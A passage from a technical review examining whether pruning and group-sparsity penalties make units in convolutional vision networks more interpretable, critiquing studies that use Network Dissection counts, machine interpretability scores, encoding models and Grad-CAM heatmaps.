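In an abstract for the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020), Abbasi-Asl and Yu apply their method to AlexNet-based models of neurons in V4, an intermediate area of the visual cortex. They also try a variant that removes the filters that contribute least to predicting the neurons' responses, rather than to classifying images. Models pruned for classification predict the responses almost as well as the full model, and models pruned for predicting the responses do better. Twenty-five filters are enough to predict the firing rates of 71 neurons with an average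 correlation of 0.51. Pruning therefore leaves few filters to inspect, but some are still hard to describe. After looking at the patterns these models select, Abbasi-Asl and Yu described some filters as detectors of curvature or texture and others as "more complicated".

In *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models*, Kamali, Suratgar and colleagues (2025) used a score instead of inspecting by eye. They modelled brain scans of six people watching films, using AlexNet's features for each film frame to predict the activity of each voxel, a small block of brain tissue. They pruned AlexNet's convolutional filters with CAR until prediction accuracy fell by 2%, which cut computation by a factor of 1.8.

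To interpret a voxel, the researchers searched 10,000 photographs for the ten with the highest predicted response. They called the interpretation stable if these ten resembled each other, and measured resemblance by the average correlation between the photographs' AlexNet features. Pruning raised this correlation by 0.04 to 0.07 in eight brain areas, but by only 0.008 in a ninth, which responds to places.

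Kamali and colleagues also tested random pruning at the same rate, a control that the earlier picture studies lack. The score dropped by 4% to 8% in the four early visual areas, which suggests that the choice of filters matters there. It stayed the same in the five higher areas. They explain that the models of these areas rely on AlexNet's fully connected layers, which the pruning does not touch. If so, it is puzzling that pruning by CAR raised the score by 0.04 to 0.06 in four of those five areas.

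A high score means that AlexNet represents the ten photographs similarly, and no human judges checked whether people could tell what the photographs had in common. Pruning also changed which photographs ranked highest. For V4, the pruned and unpruned models shared only 41% of their top 50, compared with 81% for an area that responds to faces. If the deleted filters had been purely redundant, the lists should have stayed nearly the same. The pruned model may give a more consistent account of a V4 voxel, but its account differs from the unpruned model's, and the score cannot show which is closer to what the voxel responds to.

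### Ranking feature maps

Some compression papers use "interpretable" to describe the reasoning behind a method. In *Exploiting Kernel Sparsity and Entropy for Interpretable CNN Compression*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2018) try to explain why some of a layer's input maps matter more than others. They first define the information in a map as the area it marks in an image multiplied by that area's average importance, which they measure by adding up the maps of the network's last convolutional layer.

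Calculating this for every training image would be slow, so they estimate it from the weights that read the map, meaning one channel slice from each filter. One quantity, s, is the sum of the absolute weights in these slices. The other, e, is an entropy calculated from each slice's distances to its five nearest neighbours. After rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 within the layer, they score the map as

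v = √(s / (1 + e))

In a sample of maps from a ResNet-56, s correlated with the marked area at 0.83, and e correlated with the average importance at −0.83. Li, Lin and colleagues treat low entropy as a sign that the slices are diverse. However, doubling every distance leaves the entropy unchanged, so entropy measures how evenly the slices are spaced, not how far apart they are.

The score determines how many different slices each map keeps. The layer keeps all the slices of the most important maps and none of the slices of the least important. In the remaining maps, it replaces each group of similar slices with one shared slice. The number of units to explain stays the same.

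The visual evidence comes from one layer of a ResNet-50 processing a photograph of a bird. Feature maps with low scores contain little of the bird, while those with scores near 1 contain both the bird and the background. The score therefore seems to be higher for maps that retain more of the image. A unit that responded only to the bird would be easier to name, but it could well score lower.

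## Training with a block norm and counting concept detectors

Sorting filters by eye depends heavily on the sorter's judgment, and among the researchers who worked from pictures, only Wen and colleagues used a group penalty. Varshneya and colleagues come closest to directly testing whether such a penalty makes units more interpretable. They trained convolutional networks with a penalty on blocks of filters, counted unique detectors with Network Dissection, and compared the counts with those of networks trained with weight decay.

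Their method, Concept Group Learning, also adds two losses unrelated to sparsity, so the results for networks trained with the group penalty alone are the most informative.

### How the training works

Before training, Varshneya and colleagues divide each layer's filters into equal groups by index number. With groups of eight, filters 1 to 8 form one group, filters 9 to 16 the next, and so on. The researcher chooses the number of groups and may leave some filters outside them. Each group is supposed to learn one visual concept, on the theory that several filters capture a concept more reliably than one. The training loss is

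loss = data loss + λ_bn · R_bn + λ_g · L_g + λ_s · L_s

The three added terms use no image labels. The block norm, R_bn, is the group penalty Σ ‖w_g‖ with these blocks as its groups, and it replaces weight decay. Varshneya and colleagues want it to leave a few dominant groups in each layer and to stop several groups from learning the same concept, such as "car".

The group activation loss, L_g, encourages the filters in a group to be active in the same parts of an image. It first turns each filter's activation map into a "soft receptive field", whose values between 0 and 1 show where the filter is active:

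ψ = σ(P₁ · a/S + P₂)

Here a is the map before the ReLU, S is its standard deviation over the current batch of images, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. All the filters in the network share the two learned numbers P₁ and P₂. The distance between two fields is

D(ψ₁, ψ₂) = 2‖ψ₁ − ψ₂‖₁ / (‖ψ₁‖₁ + ‖ψ₂‖₁ + ‖ψ₁ − ψ₂‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. If the fields contain only zeros and ones, this is exactly one minus their intersection over union. Take an image with four positions and the fields (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0). They share one of three active positions, so the IoU is 1/3, and the formula gives 4/(2 + 2 + 2) = 2/3. For the softer fields (0.9, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1), the sums are 1.8 and 1.6 and the differences add up to 1.4, so the distance is 2.8/4.8, or about 0.58.

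Comparing every pair of filters would be slow, so L_g uses a new random sample of pairs from each group at every training step. Each sample has three times as many pairs as the group has filters. Varshneya and colleagues also tried to make each group resemble the same-numbered group in the next layer, but they dropped this because it drove the filters to zero.

L_g compares only where filters are active, so a filter for faces and a filter for hats could satisfy it fairly well. It also has a degenerate solution when P₁ is zero, because every field is then the same constant and all the distances vanish, whatever the filters detect.

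The spatial loss, L_s, works against that solution because it penalises fields that spread across the image:

L_s = Σ ψ_j · ‖j − c‖ / Σ ψ_j, where c = Σ j · ψ_j / Σ ψ_j

The sums run over the positions j in the map, and c is the centre of the filter's activity. A filter that is equally active at two neighbouring positions has a loss of 0.5, and one that is equally active at two positions six steps apart has a loss of 3. The loss is meant to stop a filter from covering both a car and a nearby house, but it also penalises a filter that correctly marks a whole lawn or two lamps at opposite ends of a bedroom.

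### The detector counts

Varshneya and colleagues tested AlexNet on the image collection ImageNet and on Places365, which contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene. The table gives the number of unique detectors in each convolutional layer.

| Images and network | Training | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places365, AlexNet | Weight decay | 6 | 12 | 22 | 36 | 54 | 130 |
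| | Block norm | 6 | 16 | 36 | 46 | 69 | 173 |
| | Block norm and both losses | 8 | 17 | 35 | 50 | 75 | 185 |
| Places365, AlexNet with batch normalisation | Weight decay | 6 | 13 | 27 | 43 | 59 | 148 |
| | Block norm | 6 | 15 | 30 | 44 | 62 | 157 |
| | Block norm and both losses | 5 | 17 | 30 | 51 | 63 | 166 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | Weight decay | 5 | 20 | 34 | 28 | 49 | 136 |
| | Block norm | 5 | 16 | 39 | 32 | 45 | 137 |
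| | Block norm and both losses | 7 | 16 | 34 | 36 | 48 | 141 |

The sum counts a concept once for every layer that detects it, so a network with a sum of 185 detects fewer than 185 different concepts if any of them recur.

The block norm alone raised the number of detectors, summed over layers, by 43 (33%) on Places365, with nearly all of the increase in the last three layers. With batch normalisation, the gain was 9. On ImageNet it was 1, because the third and fourth layers together gained nine detectors while the second and fifth together lost eight. So the evidence that a group penalty makes units more interpretable comes largely from one network.

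Varshneya and colleagues conclude that merely replacing weight decay with the block norm can increase interpretability without a loss of accuracy. The ImageNet result hardly supports the claim about interpretability, and they report no accuracy for any network trained with the block norm alone.

They also trained VGG-16, but only with all three terms, so the results can't isolate the block norm's contribution. Over five of its later layers, the sum rose from 315 to 332 on Places365 and from 259 to 266 on ImageNet, though the count in the last layer of the ImageNet network fell from 89 to 83.

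It is also unclear whether the block norm removed any filters. Varshneya and colleagues do not report how many groups each layer had, how many reached zero or how strong the penalty was. They describe no shrinkage step or cut-off, and plain gradient descent rarely produces exact zeros. In the Places365 AlexNet, the number of unique detectors in the last two layers divided by the number of filters rose from 0.176 to 0.244. Both figures fit a total of 512 filters (90/512 and 125/512), so they evidently counted the same number of filters in both networks. The experiment may have compared a network whose groups were similarly strong with one that had a few strong groups and many weak ones. The result is still evidence about the penalty, but weaker evidence about networks that have lost most of their filters.

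A higher count of distinct concepts does not necessarily mean that the units are clearer. The block norm was partly meant to discourage duplicate detectors, and these may switch to new concepts without matching their labels any better. The total number of concept detectors and their average IoU would help to distinguish clearer units from fewer duplicates, but Varshneya and colleagues report neither.

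### Downloaded baselines

Varshneya and colleagues trained their own networks from scratch but downloaded the weight-decay baselines, the ImageNet models from the PyTorch repository and the Places365 models from an MIT repository. The two sets of networks may therefore differ in learning rate, length of training or image preprocessing as well as in the penalty.

Training details such as dropout, which randomly switches off units, can change what units detect. When Bau and colleagues removed dropout from the fully connected layers of an AlexNet, more texture detectors and fewer object detectors emerged. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, applied dropout to half of the fifth-layer units in each training batch and found far fewer interpretable units in that layer.

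The AlexNet baseline for Places365 looks suspiciously low. Bau and colleagues found that networks trained on scenes have more unique detectors in their last convolutional layer than networks trained on ImageNet, probably because a scene contains many objects. The VGG-16 baselines follow this pattern, with sums of 315 on Places365 and 259 on ImageNet, and so do the AlexNets trained with the block norm, with 173 and 137. But the AlexNet baseline has a lower sum on Places365 (130) than on ImageNet (136). If the AlexNet baselines had the same ratio as the VGG-16 baselines, the Places365 sum would be about 165, and the block norm's lead would shrink from 43 to 8. This estimate is rough, since the two designs need not have the same ratio, but it shows how much the size of the lead depends on one downloaded network.

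Varshneya and colleagues give one result per setting and mention no repeated runs. However, Bau and colleagues trained the same AlexNet from several random initialisations and found similar numbers of detectors each time. Random initialisation is therefore unlikely to explain the largest gain, of 43 detectors, though it may well explain a difference of 1 or 5.

Because the block norm replaces weight decay, even a baseline trained with the same recipe would not show whether the extra detectors came from the group structure or from a change in the overall strength of regularisation. Training another network with weaker weight decay, or none, would separate these explanations.

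### Batch normalisation

The batch-normalised networks are another reason to doubt the baseline of 130. Bau and colleagues found that batch normalisation reduced the number of unique detectors in an AlexNet trained on Places205, an earlier version of the scene collection. The network's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues found a related effect without using concept labels. They deleted one unit at a time from an AlexNet trained on scenes and measured the loss of accuracy for each class. Deleting a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points. Deleting any one of more than half of the fifth-layer units lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. In a network with batch normalisation, the largest class loss from deleting each unit was smaller in every layer, so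 individual units carried less information about particular classes.

The baselines that Varshneya and colleagues downloaded show the opposite effect, with 148 unique detectors when batch normalisation is used and 130 when it isn't. The networks they trained themselves agree with the earlier work, as adding batch normalisation lowered the total from 173 to 157 with the block norm and from 185 to 166 with all three terms. If batch normalisation does reduce the number of detectors, a comparable baseline without it should have had more than 148, and the block norm's gain would be below 25.

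Another possible explanation for the lower sums is batch normalisation, which makes a filter's length irrelevant to what the network computes and so may weaken the effect of a penalty on lengths. The small gain of 9 in the batch-normalised AlexNet is consistent with this. Retraining the two weight-decay baselines with the same recipe would help to distinguish between the explanations.

Varshneya and colleagues did try to make their losses work with batch normalisation. The normalised map a becomes γa + β before the ReLU, where γ and β are the learned scale and shift. They calculate the soft receptive field from

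τ = a + β/γ

instead of a/S. As long as γ is positive, τ is positive exactly where γa + β is. The field therefore follows the places where the ReLU lets the signal through, regardless of the scale. The change affects only the calculation of the losses, and the batch normalisation itself stays in the network.

### Coloured shapes

A small experiment on artificial images avoids the problem of an incomplete concept list. Each image contains two shapes, chosen from squares, circles and triangles, and each shape is red, blue or green. There are 15 possible concepts: three colours, three shapes and nine coloured shapes. The network has two convolutional layers with 128 and 256 filters, each 3 by 3 pixels.

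In one version, the network had to identify which of the 45 possible pairs of coloured shapes was in the image. It learned the concepts very well with any of the penalties, presumably because the task requires every concept. In the other version, it only had to say whether the image contained a square.

| Training on the square task | Concepts detected in layer 1 | Concepts detected in layer 2 | Colours in layer 2 | Shapes in layer 2 | Coloured shapes in layer 2 |
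|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 7 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Block norm | 9 | 12 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Block norm and both losses | 11 | 14 | 3 | 2 | 9 |

The weight-decay network apparently found squares without any unit that Network Dissection would label "square", perhaps by combining units for squares of particular colours. The block norm added two general shape detectors to the second layer, and the other losses added detectors for the last two coloured shapes.

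Varshneya and colleagues take this as significant evidence that their method leads a network to represent concepts that its labels do not describe. They seem to have trained the baseline themselves here, which makes the comparison cleaner than the one on photographs. But the differences are two concepts per step, and each result comes from one reported run. The second layer also had 256 filters for 15 concepts, so the experiment can't show what happens when a penalty leaves fewer units than features.

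The first-layer labels may be unreliable because a filter of 3 by 3 pixels covers only part of an outline, unless the shapes are tiny. A first-layer "triangle" detector may respond to slanted edges and pass because the matching threshold is lenient.

### The cost in accuracy

Varshneya and colleagues state that their method lowers accuracy by less than 1 percent in each case, but their ImageNet results contradict this. The table compares weight decay with the full method.

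| Images and network | Unique detectors, weight decay | Unique detectors, full method | Accuracy, weight decay | Accuracy, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places365, AlexNet | 130 | 185 | 51.14% | 50.46% |
| Places365, AlexNet with batch normalisation | 148 | 166 | 51.32% | 50.46% |
| Places365, VGG-16 | 315 | 332 | 54.91% | 54.91% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 136 | 141 | 56.30% | 55.09% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 259 | 266 | 71.79% | 70.55% |

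Both ImageNet networks lost about 1.2 percentage points of accuracy, and one gained only five detectors and the other seven. On Places365, VGG-16 gained 17 detectors with no loss of accuracy. Some of these differences may again come from the training recipe rather than the method. None of these five networks improved in both accuracy and the interpretability of individual units. In 2018, Zhou, Sun and colleagues described finding a regulariser that improves both as an open problem.

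### Whether the groups match concepts

The detector counts concern individual units. Varshneya and colleagues also assessed whether a whole group had learned a concept. They calculated a weighted sum of the number of detectors in the group and their IoU scores, and called the group aligned with the concept if the sum exceeded a threshold. They chose the threshold by hand and used the same one throughout, but they do not report its value, the weights in the sum or the share of groups that passed.

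Without a comparison, it is hard to know how many groups would pass by chance. If a layer had 256 filters, ten of them dog detectors, and the filters were divided at random into 32 groups of eight, about one group on average would contain two or more dog detectors. With dozens of concepts in the layer, several groups would appear to specialise in a concept. Applying the same rule to random groups of filters from the same network would provide the missing comparison.

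The detector counts suggest that some groups learned more than one concept. If each group had learned only one, a layer could not have more unique detectors than groups, apart from any ungrouped filters. The fifth layer of the Places365 AlexNet trained with all three terms has 256 filters and 75 unique detectors, but even groups of four would allow at most 64. Some groups must therefore have contained detectors with different labels, unless the groups were smaller than four or many filters were ungrouped. The labels may have been related, such as "dog" and "head". Still, the count rises with variety among filters, while the stated aim is for the filters in a group to learn the same thing.

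More fundamentally, the experiment cannot show that sparsity finds groups of related features. Varshneya and colleagues fixed the groups before training, and L_g then pulled the filters in each group together. If a group matches a concept, L_g is the obvious cause, and it might have the same effect without sparsity.

A better test would use the block norm alone and check whether filters in the same block share a concept more often than filters from different blocks. Varshneya and colleagues trained suitable networks but do not report this comparison. There is little theoretical reason to expect a positive result, because rotations within a block do not change the penalty, which tends to group filters by strength.

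They also interpret the length of a group's weights as its "relevance", and add the lengths in a layer to get the layer's relevance. This has some support in networks without batch normalisation, where Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that a unit's ℓ1 norm helped to predict how much accuracy the network lost when they deleted the unit, both overall and for the worst-affected class. This is evidence that the network uses the unit, but a network can also rely heavily on a group whose filters detect unrelated things.

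The pictures of activation regions add little on this point. They show that fifth-layer filters have more concentrated regions in a network trained with the spatial loss than in one trained with weight decay, but the spatial loss directly rewards that concentration.

### Related results and later work

No other group seems to have published a replication of these counts, but a different penalty has produced a similar result. *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a ResNet-34 trained with a penalty that discourages a layer's channels from duplicating one another had more unique detectors at each tested layer than an ordinary one. L_g does nearly the opposite by making the filters within each group more alike, yet adding it together with the spatial loss also raised the count. An increase in unique detectors is therefore not specific to group sparsity.

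*Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) removes one limitation of fixed groups by regrouping filters during training, so the groups can follow similarities that emerge as the network learns. Its loss makes activation maps similar within a group and different between groups, whereas Concept Group Learning has no term that directly pushes groups apart. Filters in a group still match because of a loss on their activations, and the method puts no sparsity penalty on the weights. *PICNN* (2023), which trains filters to respond to particular classes, compares its method with this one, a standard network and another class-specific method.

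A later paper by Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues, *Interpretable Tensor Fusion* (2024), assigns relevance scores to types of data, such as text, images and audio, and to their interactions. These scores are easier to interpret than scores for groups of filters because the data types have known meanings before training starts.

The most encouraging recent result for blocks comes from sparsity in activations. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) leaves a trained vision model unchanged and represents its activations using a few active blocks at a time. For each ImageNet class, the researchers searched for the single block that best detected it. Blocks detected classes better than single units at every sparsity level tested, and the advantage grew with block size. The blocks' maps were also smoother across the image. Part of the advantage may come from a block having several numbers to describe a concept,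 while a unit has only one. The method also chooses different blocks for different inputs, whereas a penalty on filter weights keeps or removes a block for all images.

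## Scoring single units in pruned networks

Varshneya and colleagues compared their own networks with downloaded ones, and they do not report whether any filters disappeared. A pruning experiment can avoid both problems, because researchers score the units of a trained network, remove a known share of its weights, retrain it and score the units again. At least two studies have done this with convolutional networks. Frankle and Bau removed only individual weights, while von Rad and Seuffert also removed whole filters in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (2024). Neither study used a group penalty.

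### Removing weights but keeping every unit

Frankle and Bau trained three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, each from different random weights, and pruned them in rounds, each time deleting the 20% of the remaining weights with the smallest magnitudes. (They wrote "highest", evidently a slip, because the method they cite removes the smallest.) This left 16.8% of the weights after eight rounds (0.8⁸) and 10.7% after ten.

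Between rounds of pruning, Frankle and Bau rewound the network by resetting the surviving weights to their values from early in the original training, then trained it again from there. Ordinary fine-tuning takes fewer steps at a low learning rate, so the units can't change much. They chose rewinding so that the smaller network could learn different units if those worked better.

They then ran Network Dissection on the 2,048 units of the network's fourth and last group of layers. They counted a unit as a concept detector if its IoU exceeded 0.05, a slightly stricter cut-off than the usual 0.04.

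In all three networks, the number of concept detectors and the number of unique detectors held steady until 16.8% of the weights remained, then began to fall. Accuracy matched the original network's down to the same point, was about one percentage point lower with 10% of the weights remaining, and fell faster after that. In their abstract, Frankle and Bau place the start of the decline in detectors later, after more than 90% of the weights are removed, apparently because the first losses were small. In the one network they broke down by type of concept, detectors for objects and scenes appeared and disappeared more than the others during pruning, and were more likely to vanish at extreme pruning rates.

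The number of concept detectors can stay steady while many individual units change. After Frankle and Bau removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the original concept detectors were still concept detectors, and about 70% of those still detected the same concept. Roughly 56% of the original detectors therefore kept their concept. Since the total had barely fallen, units that previously matched no concept must have replaced most of those that stopped being detectors.

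It is hard to say whether 56% is high or low. Frankle and Bau did not rewind and retrain an unpruned network, so some of the turnover may come from retraining alone. A unit whose IoU falls from 0.051 to 0.049 also counts as lost, although it has hardly changed.

The result is good evidence that a ResNet-50 can lose most of its connections without changing how many concepts its units match. It is weak evidence about structured sparsity, because the pruned network kept all 2,048 units and never had to represent its features with fewer.

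### Counting detectors when filters disappear

Frankle and Bau make two predictions about filter pruning. Either the network loses concepts along with its capacity or, if the deleted filters were redundant, it keeps all its concepts in fewer units.

The closest evidence on the number of filters comes from the widened AlexNets, whose fifth layer gained many unique detectors as it grew from 256 to 768 units, but few beyond that. Bau and colleagues found that the total number of concept detectors also rose. When they later tripled the second, third and fourth layers, more unique detectors appeared there too.

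These results fit both predictions, at different widths, when read from wider layers to narrower ones. If a pruned layer behaves like one trained at the smaller width, cutting the fifth layer from 2,048 units to 1,024 should lose few concepts and roughly double the number of unique detectors per unit, while cutting it to 256 should lose many concepts.

The choice between a count and a share matters even for unpruned networks. When the same researchers compared architectures, ResNet had the most unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, but VGG had the most per unit. They preferred the count because it better reflects the variety of concepts, but acknowledged that it may favour large networks.

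Pruning can easily move the two measures in opposite directions. Suppose a layer has 256 units, of which 100 are concept detectors. They cover 60 concepts, 40 with two detectors each and 20 with one. The table shows the average results of different ways of deleting half of the filters.

| What happens to the layer | Units | Concept detectors | Share of units | Unique detectors | Unique detectors per unit |
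|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 256 | 100 | 39% | 60 | 0.23 |
| Random deletion | 128 | 50 | 39% | 40 | 0.31 |
| Deletion of 40 duplicate detectors and 88 units without a label | 128 | 60 | 47% | 60 | 0.47 |
| Random deletion, after which ten detectors lose their labels in retraining, eight of them the last for their concept | 128 | 40 | 31% | 32 | 0.25 |

A paper that reported only the number of unique detectors per unit could make a damaged layer look improved. Random deletion removes a third of the concepts but raises this ratio from 0.23 to 0.31, because it also removes duplicate detectors. In the last row, ten of the surviving units have become harder to label and the layer has lost nearly half of its concepts, yet the ratio is still higher than in the full layer.

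Researchers can avoid this problem by following the same units through the experiment. If they prune only one layer, removing units cannot change what that layer's remaining units detect, so any immediate change in the share comes from which units were kept. If the remaining units' IoU scores then rise during retraining, the units themselves have become clearer. Frankle and Bau followed individual units this way but did not remove any.

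### An automatic version of the human test

Von Rad and Seuffert used a different kind of score, based on the crowd-worker test in which people predict which of two new images activates a unit more. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the workers with a program in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024) and called the result the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS). Von Rad and Seuffert use the same abbreviation but call it the Mechanistic Interpretability Score.

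1. Run the ImageNet training images through the network and average the unit's activation map over each image, which gives one number per image.
2. Take the 200 images with the highest values and the 200 with the lowest. In each set, the 180 most extreme images serve as examples and the other 20 as test images.
3. Build 20 tasks from them. Each has nine strong examples, nine weak examples, one strong test image and one weak test image.
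4. Measure how similar each test image is to each example with DreamSim, a similarity measure that its developers tuned to human judgements. It compares the images' representations in several vision networks by cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1.
5. For each test image, subtract its average similarity to the weak examples from its average similarity to the strong ones. Call the result Δ₊ for the strong test image and Δ₋ for the weak one.
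6. Turn the difference Δ₊ − Δ₋ into a probability of choosing correctly with the sigmoid function σ, and average this probability over the 20 tasks.

The last step needs a constant to set how confident the program is. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel give it as 0.16 and write it as a multiplier, but the score could then never exceed 0.65. They report scores of 0.99, so they presumably divided by it:

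p = σ((Δ₊ − Δ₋) / 0.16)

Suppose the strong test image has an average similarity of 0.5 to the strong examples and 0.2 to the weak ones, while the weak test image has averages of 0.2 and 0.25. The difference is 0.3 − (−0.05) = 0.35, and p is about 0.90. If the unit responds equally to two unrelated things, the strong test image resembles only about half of the strong examples. Its average similarity to them might fall to 0.35, and p to 0.78. The score is therefore lower for polysemantic units, but even a thoroughly polysemantic unit can score well above the chance level of 0.5. The score also misses anything that activates a unit less strongly, because the 200 top images are only about one in 6,000 of the training set.

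The program's scores correlate at 0.80 with human scores from the crowd-worker study by Zimmermann and colleagues, who published more than 130,000 responses. This is close to the maximum, because the limited number of responses per unit would keep even a perfect score from correlating much above 0.82. In a new experiment with 236 people, the units the program had rated easiest were easier than randomly chosen ones, and those it had rated hardest were harder.

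With no people to pay, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel could score every unit in 835 vision models, apart from those in the first and last layers. Several of their findings bear on pruning:

- Models with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5.
- A ResNet-50 scores above chance before any training, when many of its units respond to colour. The average reaches about 0.93 after one pass through the data and then declines as accuracy improves. The suggested explanation is that networks first learn simple detectors, such as colours and basic shapes, and later replace them with complex ones that are harder to recognise.
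- Wider convolutional and linear layers tend to score higher, as one would expect if units in narrow layers have to share features. Other differences between layers, such as depth, may contribute.

Pruning might therefore raise a network's score by reducing its accuracy, but also lower the score by removing filters.

### GoogLeNet with fewer filters

Von Rad and Seuffert pruned GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), an ImageNet classifier, by removing whole filters, individual weights, or input channels. They call the last of these connection sparsity. Only filter pruning reliably reduces the number of units to explain. Removing an input channel stops one branch from receiving a feature map, but GoogLeNet sends each map to several parallel branches, so the map may still matter to another branch and the unit that produces it usually remains.

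Most of the pruned networks were retrained for 50 epochs. Input-channel pruning preserved accuracy best. With 60% of the weights removed, the network reached 72.3% accuracy, compared with 72.1% for an unpruned GoogLeNet also trained for 50 more epochs. With 80% removed, it reached 70.5%.

The correlation between pruning rate and average MIS was 0.092, which von Rad and Seuffert describe as no significant relationship. The pruning rate therefore accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the scores. They write in their introduction that the score indicates pruned networks "might become more interpretable", but this correlation doesn't support that.

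The correlation of 0.092 pools eight series of pruned networks. Four of them lost filters, three lost input channels and one lost single weights, and two of the eight were not retrained. If filter pruning raised the score and another method lowered it, the pooled correlation could still be near zero. Von Rad and Seuffert do not say how many networks they scored. With 30 independent networks, a correlation of 0.092 would be compatible with a true one anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.4. They also don't give a separate correlation for the filter-pruned networks, which would be more useful.

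### High scores at chance accuracy

Some networks that von Rad and Seuffert pruned without retraining classified only about 0.1% of images correctly, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. The units in these networks still had high scores. Von Rad and Seuffert point out that these results are compatible, because a network that mostly distinguishes colours would classify badly even though anyone could predict what activates its units. The above-chance score of the untrained ResNet-50 fits this explanation.

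The machine interpretability score (MIS) measures whether the images at each end of a unit's activation range look alike, not whether the unit detects anything useful for the task. Pruning could turn a dog detector into a detector of brown patches and leave the score unchanged, or even raise it, whereas Network Dissection would at least give the unit a different label. The MIS is therefore a poor tool for showing that a pruned network has kept its features, though it can still show whether people could predict what the remaining units respond to. Comparing networks of similar accuracy would make that test fairer.

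Von Rad and Seuffert's scores also seem to differ from the ones people validated. Their plotted averages, including the one for the unpruned GoogLeNet, lie between roughly 0.65 and 0.75, while those in the comparison of 835 models ran from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. Von Rad and Seuffert do not explain the gap. They also found consistently low scores in the final layer, where each unit stands for one class and its strongest images should mostly show the same kind of object. In three pruned networks, a class unit's score had almost no correlation with how accurately the network recognised that class. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel left this layer out of their comparison, so the low scores may reflect a limit of the method, but they could also come from how von Rad and Seuffert calculated them.

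Deleted filters also complicate scoring. If researchers set a filter's weights to zero but leave it in the network, its unit gives the same output for every image, so there are no strongest or weakest images to compare. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel exclude such constant units, while von Rad and Seuffert do not mention them. If each one were scored at the chance level of 0.5, a layer with 80% of its filters deleted would average only 0.6 even if every remaining filter scored a perfect 1. The averages von Rad and Seuffert plot are higher, so they probably left the constant units out or scored them on arbitrarily chosen images.

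For these reasons, the GoogLeNet result is weak evidence that filter removal has no effect. It does count against a large, general improvement in the predictability of pruned units, which would probably have shown up even in a pooled, noisy comparison. A modest effect in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Unit scores since 2025

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, scored units in DeiT-III, a vision transformer. It processes an image as a sequence of patches and has no stack of convolutional filters. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the individual weights, so every unit survived here too. Zhang then selected the 50 units in the last block with the largest estimated influence on the network's output for each class, and scored them in two ways.

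Discriminability is the probability that a random image of the class activates the unit more than a random image of another class, or one minus this probability if the unit responds less to the class. A value of 0.5 means the unit's activation doesn't distinguish the class from the rest, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Label entropy measures how widely the unit's strongest responses spread over the 1,000 classes. It is 0 if they all fall on one class, about 2.3 if they are divided equally among ten, and about 6.9 if among all 1,000.

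Units in the pruned and fine-tuned networks were less discriminative than those in the original. Fine-tuning alone made units even less discriminative, so fine-tuning caused the loss and pruning recovered part of it. Comparing the pruned networks only with the original would have wrongly suggested that pruning caused the loss. Neither Frankle and Bau nor von Rad and Seuffert report scoring a network fine-tuned without pruning, so retraining may have masked a small benefit of pruning in their results as well.

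Other recent studies examine different levels of the network. *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (2025) uses magnitude-based pruning and cites the GoogLeNet result to support the view that pruning and interpretability are unrelated, which overstates what that result shows. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) examines heatmaps and extracted concepts instead of scoring units.

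None of these studies uses a group penalty. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have scored a convolutional network's units before and after such a penalty removed some of its filters, though one may exist.

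## Heatmaps, human judges and circuits in pruned networks

Heatmaps and circuits help explain individual decisions, such as why a network labelled a particular photograph "dog", which scores for single units do not. A heatmap marks the parts of the image that influenced the decision, and a circuit is the part of the network that produced it. Most studies that applied these tools to sparse networks removed individual weights but kept every unit.

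### What a heatmap shows

The usual method is Grad-CAM, which starts from the activation maps A₁, A₂, … of a network's last convolutional layer. For each map, it calculates how much the score of the chosen class would change if the map's values rose, and averages this over all positions to get a weight α. The heatmap is

ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

enlarged to the size of the image.

The sum doesn't show what the individual units do. Suppose two units have activations of 2 and 0 at some position and weights of 0.5 and 0.1. Together they contribute 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.1 = 1 to the heatmap. Rotating the pair of maps by 45 degrees and undoing the rotation in the next step changes the activations to 1.41 and 1.41 and the weights to 0.28 and 0.42, but the sum is still 1. Any such rotation of a whole layer also preserves the sum. The random rotation that removed 80% of the unique detectors in AlexNet's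 fifth layer would therefore have left the layer's Grad-CAM heatmaps unchanged.

Polysemantic units can produce tidy heatmaps too. If a unit responds to both dog noses and metal poles, its heatmap for a photograph of a dog with no pole will mark only the nose. A heatmap that covers the dog therefore shows which pixels mattered, but not whether the units behind it respond to one thing or several.

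### Asking crowd workers

Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Less Is More*, tested whether people find the heatmaps of pruned networks more convincing. They trained a VGG-16 on ten easily distinguished classes, such as churches and golf balls, then repeatedly removed the smallest individual weights from each convolutional layer and retrained the network. A compression rate of 2 leaves half of these weights, and a rate of 32 leaves about 3%. Since the convolutional layers hold about 15 million of VGG-16's 138 million parameters, a rate of 2 removes roughly 5% of the whole network.

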